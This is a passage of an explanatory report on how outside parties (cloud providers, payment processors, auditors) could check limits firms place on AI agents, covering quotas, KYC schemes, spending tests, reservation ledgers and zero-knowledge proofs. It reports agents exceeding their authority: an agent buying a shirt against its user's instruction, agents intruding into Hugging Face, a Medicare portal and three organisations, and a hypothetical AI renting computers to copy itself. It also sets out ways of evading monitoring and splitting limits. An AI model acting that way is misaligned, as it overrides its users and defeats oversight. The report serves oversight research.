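The provider enforces the role, so it refuses an agent's request to create a machine for a helper, regardless of the agent's prompt. The quota limits the number of agents less exactly, because it allows either 20 machines with two processors each or 40 with one, and a single machine can run several agents.

A budget alert stops spending only if the customer attaches an action to it, as this firm does at $60. Charges can also take hours to reach the billing system. If a faulty program rents machines at $40 an hour and the charges arrive eight hours late, the program will have spent $320 before the block takes effect.

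The budget covers only cloud charges. To limit purchases to $500 a day, the firm would need a card limit or a payment service such as AWS's spending sessions. The policy also doesn't cover human approval of purchases above $100, because a provider of rented computers doesn't know the prices of the items the agent buys.

The firm's administrators can change the role and the budget at any time. Cloud companies usually set the quotas, and customers have to request an increase. But the provider judges those requests by whether it can supply the machines, and it has no reason to hold the firm to a public promise of 20 agents. If the provider's quota is higher than 40 processors, the firm has to set its own lower limit, which an administrator can remove.

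The account's audit log normally records who changed these settings, what they changed and when. AWS, for example, keeps these records for 90 days by default in a history that customers cannot edit. A firm that wants a longer record has to store its own copy, which its administrators may be able to delete.

An outsider could learn more from this log than from the settings. If the firm raised its ceiling to 80 processors on Saturday and lowered it again on Monday, an inspector who checked the settings on Tuesday would find nothing wrong, while the log would show both changes. But the inspector would need legal authority or the firm's permission to read it. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that providers share records with governments in response to enforceable requests.

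### Products that give agents an identity

A cloud account may contain many programs that are not agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human identity. Counting a firm's machine accounts would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many agents it runs.

Newer products give agents their own identities. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own entry in the customer's directory, where administrators can set its access rules and distinguish its logins from an employee's. Amazon's AgentCore Identity also stores the credentials agents use for outside services, so Amazon could have a record of which services an agent holds credentials for.

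Several copies of an agent can share one of these identities, so counting identities gives only a rough idea of the number of instances. SPIFFE's credentials for running programs are better for counting because they can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent.

Otsuka and colleagues find that no single product covers the whole lifecycle of an agent's identity. Saviynt manages how organisations register and retire agents, Astrix searches for existing machine accounts, and HashiCorp's Vault issues short-lived credentials to running programs. These products use incompatible formats, which would make it hard to combine their records into one history of what an agent was allowed to do and what it did.

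### Should cloud companies have to identify large customers?

Banks have to identify their customers, a duty called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that provide very large amounts of computing power. They wanted the US government to know who was developing the most powerful models. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips through the cloud.

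The scheme would work like this:

1. The provider adds up how much computing each customer uses.
2. Before a customer crosses a set threshold, the provider verifies the company and the people who own or control it.
3. The customer explains what the computing is for, and the provider watches for use that doesn't fit the explanation.
4. The provider keeps records and reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government.

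The threshold would be a total number of calculations, which the provider can estimate from its bills. If a customer rents $n$ chips for $t$ seconds, and each chip can perform $r$ operations a second, the most the customer could have used is

$$C = n \times t \times r.$$

A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would perform about $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ in a year. The US government's October 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for most models, and roughly 3,200 such chips would take a year to reach it. If the 20-agent firm ran its own model on eight of them for a year, it would reach about 0.25% of that threshold.

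Egan and Heim deliberately excluded the computing that runs finished models from their proposal. A threshold designed for training would miss nearly every firm that only uses agents.

The one case they mention that involves agents directly is an AI system that might try to rent computers without permission, for example to copy itself. Identity checks could stop it because it is not a legal entity. But the checks would not stop an agent that rented machines in its firm's name, even if the firm had not authorised it.

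Customers could also avoid the threshold by dividing a project among several providers. Similarly, when banks had to report transactions above $10,000, people began splitting them into smaller ones. Cloud companies could compare customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law might restrict this.

### Does computing volume distinguish agents from other software?

Cloud providers can distinguish training a large model from most other work. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, training in 2024 used tens of thousands of chips that ran at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data in regular patterns and sent little to the internet. Providers could probably also recognise when a customer was running models on a large scale.

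Recognising agents is harder because agents and chatbots use the same kind of computing. A thousand agents editing code could put the same load on the chips as a chatbot answering thousands of customers. Heavy internet traffic might suggest agents, but chatbots that search the web produce it too.

For most firms the signal is even weaker, because the model runs on another company's chips, which also handle other customers' requests. The machines these firms rent run only a small program that sends text and waits for replies, so their cloud provider would have little reason to suspect an agent.

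Chan and colleagues would therefore extend oversight only to very large deployments, where one user might control a vast number of agents. The compute provider would identify customers using large amounts of computing and find out whether they were running agents. It could then ask those that were for proof of measures such as identifiers and activity logs. Computing volume doesn't show whether a customer is running agents, so the provider would probably have to ask, and the customer could lie.

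Such oversight also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring the customers of the few dominant providers would amount to monitoring much of society. Attackers could also steal the information from a provider with poor security.

Providers find it much easier to cut customers off. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a company renting out computing power can restrict or end access at any time, while a company that has sold its chips cannot. But if the 20-agent firm started a 21st agent, suspending its account would stop all of them, and perhaps its website too. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists milder options, such as reducing the customer's capacity or shutting down one task. To stop only the 21st agent, the provider would need to know which task it was.

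### What happened to the US customer-identification rule?

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It would also have made them report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks (National Law Review). The proposal implemented a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and part of the October 2023 order on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024).

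The proposal would have exempted providers with an approved programme to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* examines this exemption. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have identified the 20-agent firm if that firm were American.

The rule's current status is unclear. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order dates from his own first term, but the department does not seem to have finalised the identity checks or formally withdrawn them.

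A separate rule has since introduced some customer checks through export controls. In November 2026 the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting computers in third countries.

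Under this rule, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppliers must ask whether the data centre's customers are based in those countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that existing arrangements above the limit need a licence within 90 days.

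The rule also gives data centres a reason to disclose information about their customers. If a data centre refuses, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A regulator could apply the same approach to autonomy caps by treating a firm that withheld its cloud logs as if it had exceeded its limit. The present rule covers where customers are based and how much computing they get, but not how much authority they give their agents.

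### What Anthropic could learn about its customers' agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much a model provider can find out when it tries. The study used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. It also used a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, so they had Anthropic's Claude model classify much of it.

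| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) time Claude worked before stopping | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Time exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 | Claude Code | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | Claude Code | About 20% for newer users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
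| Tool calls from agents that seemed to have a safeguard | Public API | 80% |
| Tool calls that seemed to involve a person | Public API | 73% |
| Tool calls that seemed irreversible | Public API | 0.8% |

Anthropic can see whether a Claude Code user has turned on automatic approval, so it has evidence of the agent's permissions as well as its actions. It can also count users, as in a later Anthropic study that covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

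The running times are weaker evidence of a cap, because a user who let Claude work for 45 minutes may have been willing to let it run all night. Faster models also finish the same work sooner, so turns could get shorter even as users delegated more.

Anthropic thinks interruptions rise because experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It therefore advises governments against requiring approval for every action. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

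Anthropic could see much less of agents that other companies had built. It could not reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so one agent making 1,000 calls could look the same as 20 agents making 50 each. It could not measure how long these agents ran, and it could not always tell whether their actions were real. Some apparent cryptocurrency trades may have been simulations, and many apparent data thefts were probably security tests.

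The figure of 73% for human involvement is also uncertain. Anthropic treats it as an upper bound because, when it checked Claude's classifications, it found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic acknowledges that customers may review an agent's work later, where it can't see them do so. Counting those reviews could raise the true figure above 73%.

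The study also leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform, to protect their privacy. This makes sense for a study of general trends, but it could hide the unusual deployments that someone checking a cap would most want to find.

Even with full access to the text, a model provider could not be sure whether a person had approved an action. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent runs on Claude and asks to buy a $140 keyboard. Anthropic receives the tool call and the reply from the firm's software. If the reply is "approved by manager", Anthropic cannot tell whether a manager looked at the request or the software adds those words to every purchase.

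## Can outsiders work out a limit from the actions they see?

Payment companies and online services mostly see what an agent did, so outsiders have to infer its limit from those actions. But a purchasing agent that never spends more than $380 in a day might have a $400 limit, or a $5,000 limit and nothing else to buy.

### What successes and refusals show

A successful payment shows that the limit is at least as high as the total it reached, provided someone enforces the limit. A refusal shows that the limit is below the total the payment would have reached, provided the limit was the reason for the refusal. Suppose an agent's payments bring its total for the day to $495, and the card issuer then refuses one that would have brought it to $510. If $L$ is the daily limit,

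$$\$495 \le L < \$510.$$

Both conditions matter. An agent whose $300 limit exists only in its prompt can still spend $380. And without seeing a refusal, an outsider can't put an upper bound on the limit, however many months of payments they examine.

| What the outsider sees | What it shows about an enforced daily limit |
|---|---|
| Highest daily total is $380, no refusals | At least $380 |
| $495 accepted, $510 refused because of the limit | At least $495 and below $510 |
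| $495 accepted, $510 refused as suspected fraud | At least $495 |
| $495 accepted, $510 refused for an unknown reason | At least $495, and possibly below $510 |

Issuers also refuse payments because an account is short of money, a card has expired or the merchant's category is blocked. The merchant may learn only that the payment failed. An outsider who mistakes one of these refusals for a spending limit will think the firm's limit is lower than it is.

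Even a refusal caused by the limit can mislead. Suppose an agent with a $500 limit has spent $300, and a hotel has placed a $150 hold on the agent's card. The issuer refuses a further $60 payment because it would bring the total to $510. Someone who counts only completed payments would conclude that the limit is below $360.

### Testing a limit on purpose

An auditor can search for the limit with test payments if the firm and the bank allow it. For example, the auditor might find that payments totaling $495 succeed but one that would bring the total to $510 fails. If another $5 then succeeds and a further $1 fails, the limit is at least $500 and below $501. A refused payment leaves the total unchanged, so the auditor can halve the remaining range with each attempt, narrowing a $1,000 range to $1 in about ten attempts.

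A quick series of odd amounts also resembles the way thieves test stolen cards, so the card issuer may start refusing payments as suspected fraud. The auditor therefore needs the issuer's reason for each refusal.

Tests are better at disproving a firm's claim than confirming it. One accepted payment that brings the total to $501 disproves a $500 limit, and one $140 purchase that nobody approved disproves the firm's approval rule. A refusal supports the claim only for that card at that moment, because the firm can temporarily lower the limit for the test.

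The auditor also has to know who refused the payment. If the firm's own software blocked it, the auditor learns nothing about what the issuer would have done. An issuer willing to explain its refusals could also disclose the limit and every change to it. The auditor would learn more from that than from test payments, which would then be useful mainly for checking that the issuer enforces the limit it reports.

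### Sixty agents and three payment processors

Suppose the firm with four limits secretly runs 60 agents and splits them equally among three payment processors. Each processor enforces the $500 daily limit correctly.

| | Agents | Permitted spending per day |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's public claim | 20 | $10,000 |
| What each processor sees | 20 | $10,000 |
| All three processors together | 60 | $30,000 |

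No processor sees anything wrong. The three would have to recognise that they serve the same firm and compare their records to detect the breach.

If every agent has its own identifier, the combined list contains 60 identifiers, which would expose the firm. But the firm could reuse the same 20 names at each processor. The list would then look correct, so the processors would also need to add up the spending under each name. If the 20 names together spend more than $10,000 in a day, at least one will appear to have spent more than $500, which would also expose the firm.

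The firm could still avoid detection by spending less. If each of the 60 agents spent $150, the total would be $9,000, and each of the 20 reused names would account for only $450. All the payments would be consistent with the firm's claims, even though its agents had permission to spend $30,000. The processors could detect this only by comparing the limits they enforce as well as the payments. They would then find that each name had three separate $500 limits.

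In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that some failures that arise between agents are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They suggest that organisations whose agents deal with each other share rules and infrastructure. But they do not examine cases in which the people in charge break those rules, and a firm that hides 40 agents may well break them too.

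### Ten purchases of $90

The firm requires approval only for purchases above $100, so its agents could spend $900 without approval by making ten purchases of $90. One agent couldn't make all ten in a day, because the sixth would bring its total to $540, which is over its daily limit. Two agents could make five each.

The firm has followed its rule literally, but it may have defeated the rule's purpose, depending on what the agents bought. Buying ten unrelated office supplies may be harmless, but a person should probably have approved buying ten parts of one $900 computer.

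To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need an identifier linking the purchases to one task, and a running total of what the agents had spent on it without approval. If the $100 threshold applied to that total, the second purchase would need a person's approval because it would bring the total to $180. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that companies should check agents' purchases both one by one and over the history of a task, since an attacker can get around a spending limit with a series of small purchases.

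Some effects of purchases don't appear in a spending total. Thoughtworks gives the example of ten permitted purchases that together make a company dependent on one supplier or spread its sensitive data across several services. A payment company that added up every charge would still miss the renewal terms in the contracts.

### Linking records held by different companies

Anyone adding up actions across companies has to establish which records belong together. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the person's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links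 the charge to the instruction.

The retailer had no reason to refuse the order. The person may have given the agent's software access to the shop weeks earlier, so its access token still allowed purchases. The new restriction existed only in the agent provider's system.

Luitel sets out five conditions for making such purchases accountable:

- A verifiable record ties the user's account to the agent and the task at a specific time.
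- The agent has limits specific to that task.
- Companies can reliably link their records of the transaction.
- Someone checks each action before it happens.
- Investigators can detect any later change to the records.

In his design, the agent's provider turns the request into rules that other companies can apply. For the shirt, the agent may search for 15 minutes, but may not buy anything or give another agent permission to buy. The user approves these rules and the provider signs them. Every request then includes a random task reference, which each company stores. At checkout, the retailer reads the signed rules and refuses the order, even though the access token would allow it.

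AP2's signed mandates meet some of these conditions, but Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss in a dispute. He also discusses the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026. It would generally require agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records.

The design works best when the user wants the facts known, as in the shirt dispute. A firm that runs its own agents may issue the task references itself, and it could give each of its ten $90 purchases a different one. Luitel also wants task references to be short-lived, because even a random label can let companies track someone's activity. This protects shoppers, but it also prevents anyone from using the references to count a firm's agents over a month. To detect the 60 agents, the processors would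 need a lasting identifier for the firm, preferably one based on their own identity checks.

### Reserving money before a payment

Linked records can reveal a breach after it happens. To prevent one, whoever enforces the limit has to know how much of the total remains before each payment. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that may pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. Under their Provable Authority protocol, the agent would pay a $3,800 invoice like this:

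1. The agent proposes the payment. The system computes a digital fingerprint of the details, including the amount and the destination account.
2. The system checks the payment against the agent's current authority and the company's rules.
3. A ledger sets aside $3,800 of the monthly total, so no other payment can use it.
4. The system issues a credential that works only for this payment and expires within seconds or minutes.
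5. The software that connects to the bank computes the fingerprint again from the actual payment instruction. If the two match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

If $5,000 of the monthly total remains and two $4,000 requests arrive together, the ledger handles them one at a time, so the first succeeds and the second fails. The monthly total also limits how much the agent can spend by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The agent can make six $4,000 payments in a month, but a seventh would exceed the $25,000 total.

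A $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs approval from two people, but their approval doesn't raise the agent's own limits.

Blackburn and colleagues propose this design but report no tests of it, and they acknowledge that not all existing payment systems accept the design's credentials. A bank or processor would therefore need to add a separate check.

Zhu and Wang (2026) tested a related method in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. They start with a case in which reservations fail. Two agents, A and B, may make one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends one, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes the payment failed and releases the money. B spends it on a second payment. A's original payment then goes through, and the agents have made three payments when only two were allowed.

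Zhu and Wang would keep the money reserved until the system receives authenticated evidence of what happened. If none arrives, nobody can spend that money again. They checked a limited model of the method by computer and ran experiments in which they deliberately crashed two programs. The total held in every sequence of failures they evaluated. Their checks also caught a deliberately faulty version that released money after a timeout. They did not test the method in a production system.

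Reservations can also leave money unused. In an experiment in the paper *Token Budgets* (2026), three helpers shared a budget of 60 units. Each had to reserve 31 units before starting, so only one reservation could fit at a time, leaving 29 units unused. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, also reserves the maximum a task might use and corrects the figure afterwards. If the actual use is unknown, it charges the maximum.

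Reservations could hold the firm to $10,000 a day across three processors, but only if the processors coordinated, for example by checking a shared ledger before each payment. If they could not reach the ledger, Zhu and Wang's argument implies that they could be sure of staying within the limit only by dividing it in advance, for example into about $3,333 each. A firm that used only one processor would then have to stop after spending a third of its limit. The processors would also have to know about one another, and the firm has no reason to tell them.

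### Proving that a limit holds without revealing the amounts

A firm may not want competitors to know how much its agents spend. A zero-knowledge proof lets the firm show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Gopalakrishna built a system that can prove an amount is below a known cap (*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, 2026).

The agent's side first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It fixes a value without revealing it. For an amount $v$, the commitment is

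$$C_v = vG + rH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is a secret random number that hides $v$. Anyone who knows the cap can then compute

$$\text{cap} \cdot G - C_v = (\text{cap} - v)G - rH,$$

which is a commitment to the amount left under the cap. The agent's side proves that both $v$ and the amount left are between zero and a fixed maximum. If $v$ is $380 and the cap is $500, the amount left is $120 and the proof works. If $v$ is $620, the amount left would be negative, so no valid proof is possible.

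In Gopalakrishna's main example, an agent proves that a $7.35 million order is under a $10 million cap. Creating such a proof took about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and checking it took 1 millisecond, which is fast enough to do both before each payment. The system also rejected altered proofs and proofs reused for a different order.

Such a proof shows that spending stayed below $500, but the agent may have had permission to spend much more. To prove anything about how much the agent was allowed to spend, the firm would need a commitment to the limit itself, ideally signed by the bank that enforces it. The firm could then prove that the limit was no higher than $500 without revealing that it was, say, $420.

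*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes proofs that would let an agent show that its user had signed a mandate and that the purchase was within it, without revealing the price or the limit. This may satisfy a merchant, who only needs to know that the agent is allowed to buy the item. The proof would not help someone checking the firm's public claim, because the hidden limit could be $1 million.

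Commitments can also be added together, so each of the three processors could sign a commitment to the total of the daily limits it enforces for the firm, and anyone could combine the three into a commitment to the overall total. With 60 agents, that overall total would be $30,000, so the firm could not prove that it was $10,000 or less. The public would not learn the total at any one processor.

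Similar methods can limit or check other activity:

- *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes letting an auditor verify how much text agents' models process without reading their messages.
- *MAGIQ* (2026) limits the number of messages between two agents by giving one of them a fixed supply of one-use codes, which the other can check. The limit holds if at least one of the agents is honest, so it offers no assurance when the same firm controls both.
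- Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes a way for websites to limit agents' requests without tracking their users, much like the proposal by Rescorla and Barnes.

All these proofs depend on accurate records. A firm could commit to $380 when its agent had spent $620, and the proof would still be valid for the false figure. Gopalakrishna suggests having the system that holds the original record sign the commitment. Another option is to create the proof in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that can show which program it is running. Gopalakrishna tested the enclave method only with a simulated authority in place of secure hardware.

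Accurate records can still be incomplete. Gopalakrishna notes that no proof can constrain an action that an agent can take without one. If the firm tells an auditor about only one of its three processors, that processor can sign an accurate commitment to $10,000, and the firm can prove that its agents are within the public limit. The proof would be valid, but the auditor would still not know about the other 40 agents.

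## Which agent activity do outside parties miss?

The three payment processors could have exposed the firm with 60 agents by combining their records. But much of what agents do happens entirely inside the organisation that runs them, so no outside company has a record of it. In other cases an outside company has a record, but nobody realises an agent was responsible.

### Work that stays inside the company

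Suppose a software company owns its computers and runs its own login server. It uses a model that anyone can download and run, so it doesn't need a model provider either. Overnight, one of its agents reads the company's code, rewrites part of it, runs 200 tests and starts an experiment on the company's chips. It then chooses the best result and passes it to another agent.

A company's agent may buy nothing and use its access tokens only inside the company. If the company let it delete all the company's code, or run for a month without review, no bank, credential issuer or online service would notice.

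Reid and colleagues use "singular governance" to describe a system in which one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system alone. Their example is an organisation that processes claims with its own agents. If that organisation is an insurer, a customer whose claim fails will see the decision but may not learn whether an agent made it or how large a claim the agent could have approved. The insurer has more control than it would if its agents dealt with other companies' agents, but outsiders can check less of the agents' activity.

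### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own agents

AI companies are the most important case, because their internal agents help build the next models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of this work AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power, using only the company's own figures.

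For the first measure, Anthropic rated its research tasks on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the levels, which run from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no person involved). The figures for August imply this division:

| Level | What it means | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works with no person involved | None in any area measured |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
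| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL2 and below | AI does less, or nothing | Under 10% |

The difference between "leads" and "collaborates" depends on how closely someone directed the work, which leaves little trace outside the company. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders cannot recalculate the figures, though the rise since March is still useful evidence of a trend.

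In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the company's total may be higher. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, by Soni, reports that the company's agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent averaged about one decision every 80 seconds. Very few of those decisions would have involved a purchase or a login at another company.

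Anthropic's own software checks every action before the agent carries it out. In one month it blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely attempted forbidden actions, or that the software missed many of them. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the results of a deliberate attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring, but that was five months before the period these figures cover.

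People inside the company personally see only a small part of this activity. According to Raj, the monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review and escalates about 50 of them to a person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some now build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

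Outsiders can judge a promise of human supervision only if they know which actions a person looked at. Anthropic's published figures are far less detailed than that.

### What an outside evaluator could add

Anthropic let METR interview staff and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, to assess how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

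METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies, including Anthropic, give it access to their models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say when information had been removed, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

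Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument if faster AI development is dangerous, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to make the result look good.

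The assessment is also weak evidence about any limit on delegation, because research can speed up when agents have more authority, when the models are better, or when the company has more chips. METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

### Traces that internal agents leave outside

A company that uses its agents only internally still has suppliers. None of them sees what the agents are allowed to do, but their records could show that something has changed.

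| Trace | What it could suggest | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and electricity bills | How much computing the company can do | The same chips can train models, run agents or serve customers |
| Bills from a model provider | How much text the company's software processes | A company that runs its own model receives no such bill |
| Accounts at an outside code-hosting service | Code changes at a rate or hour that suggests automation | Simple scripts also change code at night |
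| Job adverts | A shift from doing the work to supervising it | Companies change their hiring for many reasons |
| Public configuration files | Which tasks people have prepared agents to do | The files don't show whether anyone used them |

According to Anthropic's figures, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. A supplier could not have worked out either percentage, even if it knew exactly how much electricity or computing Anthropic had bought that week.

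A company's job adverts are public and may be a useful clue to its use of agents. Wilmers and colleagues report that as agents spread, junior roles made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical knowledge. Similar changes in job adverts would suggest at most that people were supervising more work. They would not show whether an agent could spend $500 or delete a database.

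### What configuration files on GitHub show

The largest public source is GitHub, where programmers share the instructions they write for agents. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied "skill" files, which briefly describe a task and when to use the skill, then give full instructions for the agent. They argue that writing a skill file shows a stronger commitment than asking a chatbot a question, because the writer has to set out a procedure for the agent to repeat.

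They started with 3,797,117 files from 282,200 public projects, recorded in July 2026, but could retrieve the contents of only about half. They then removed files without instructions, as well as descriptions that were very short, not in English, unrelated to work, or duplicates. This left 887,568.

To see which jobs the skills resembled, they compared each description with nearly 18,000 work tasks from a US Department of Labor database. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score for an occupation $j$ is

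$$\text{AAI}_j = \sum_{t} w_{jt} \times \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \text{sim}(t,s),$$

where $\text{sim}(t,s)$ is the similarity between task $t$ and skill $s$, $|S|$ is the number of skills, and $w_{jt}$ is the importance of the task in that occupation. AAI stands for "Agentic Adoption Index". If an occupation had two equally important tasks with average similarities of 0.20 and 0.10, it would score 0.15.

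Computer programmers scored highest (0.191) and oral surgeons lowest (0.041). Scores rose with wages in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with wages in those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether highly educated professionals' work is harder to write down or the professionals choose not to write it down. About 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace gave similar results.

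The index is a poor guide to how much authority people delegate. It doesn't count agents, and the average hides small groups of skills. For example, 1,000 new skills for dental surgeons would be about 0.1% of the sample and would hardly change the score. Lee and colleagues also analysed only the skills' descriptions. Permission settings are usually elsewhere, and a skill whose instructions required human approval would look the same as one without that rule.

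The study also found only a weak relationship with how people in each occupation use Anthropic's Claude (a rank correlation of 0.26) and a stronger one with what AI could technically do (0.56). Lee and colleagues suggest that conversation records understate how far people have committed to automating their work. Alternatively, many people may publish skills for tasks that agents could do, but few companies use them.

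The people who write these files are also unusual. Lee and colleagues describe them as mostly technically sophisticated early adopters. The files show what someone configured, not what an agent did, and a company that wanted to hide its agents' authority would keep its files private. At most, these files can give a regulator an early sign of which kinds of work to ask about.

### Activity that outsiders saw but did not recognise

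In 2026, agents caused several security incidents in which they did reach another organisation. The table lists three, ordered by when the activity began.

| What happened | When | Who made it known, and when | Time before the link to an agent was known outside the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly | From April | Anthropic, publicly, on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
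| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government received word on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | At least a week after it ended |

These dates don't always show who noticed first. Hugging Face must have known about the intrusion by 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. In the Medicare case, the long delay suggests the portal's operators either missed the visit or didn't connect it with OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosure date doesn't show when any of the three organisations first noticed a problem.

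Identifiers seem to have been little help. If the agents at Hugging Face had presented a reliable identifier that named OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company on the day it found the intrusion. With the same identifier, the Medicare portal's operators could have known whom to call in June. But these agents were acting outside their permission, so they probably did not identify themselves.

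### Detection, attribution and refusal

Hugging Face's case shows that an organisation can detect an intrusion before anyone identifies the intruder as an agent. Security staff look for unusual access to their own systems, which works whether the intruder is a person, a simple script or an AI model. A quieter agent gives them less to notice. The Medicare agent opened files, and an intruder that only reads files may leave no damage.

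Hugging Face could not tell whose agent was behind the intrusion from its own records, which showed only what had reached its systems. OpenAI could compare the intrusion with its records of what its agents had been doing. The agent was identified because OpenAI checked, had kept usable records and was willing to say what it found. A small firm running a downloaded model might do none of these things. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed did not log or audit their agents' actions.

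A complete account also took much longer than identifying the company. On 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had traced the intrusion, METR published its independent investigation of how the agents had behaved and worked together. Victims of most attackers could expect slower answers, because OpenAI owned or controlled the model provider, cloud accounts and agent software involved.

A service can block an agent without identifying it as one. A portal that lets only authorised users open a file will block an unauthorised agent, even if it classifies the agent as a person. Hugging Face and the Medicare portal could both have blocked the agents' actions but did not. Better security at the service may therefore do more to prevent unauthorised access than better labelling of agents.

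The same defence does not help when an agent has valid permission but exceeds a limit that only its deployer knows, as with the agent that ordered a shirt against its user's instructions.

In the Anthropic cases, the company intended its agents to stay within a test but set the tests up incorrectly, so the agents could reach more than it believed. If an outsider had asked Anthropic in April what those agents could do, an honest answer could have been wrong. An outside service's record can therefore help correct a deployer's mistake as well as expose a lie, provided somebody tells the deployer about it.

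The Medicare visit came 23 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and OpenAI received no warning from Medicare in that time. If the portal's operators had reported the visit to OpenAI that week, the company would have had a reason to examine its agents' internet access before July. A report might not have prevented the later intrusion, which involved a different task.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI eventually paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no power to order that pause itself.

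### Why the incidents do not give a detection rate

To calculate how often outsiders detect unauthorised agents, someone would need to know how many there were, including those nobody noticed. Public incidents give only part of the top half of that fraction. An incident becomes public if somebody notices it, somebody traces it to an agent, and somebody who knows decides to disclose it:

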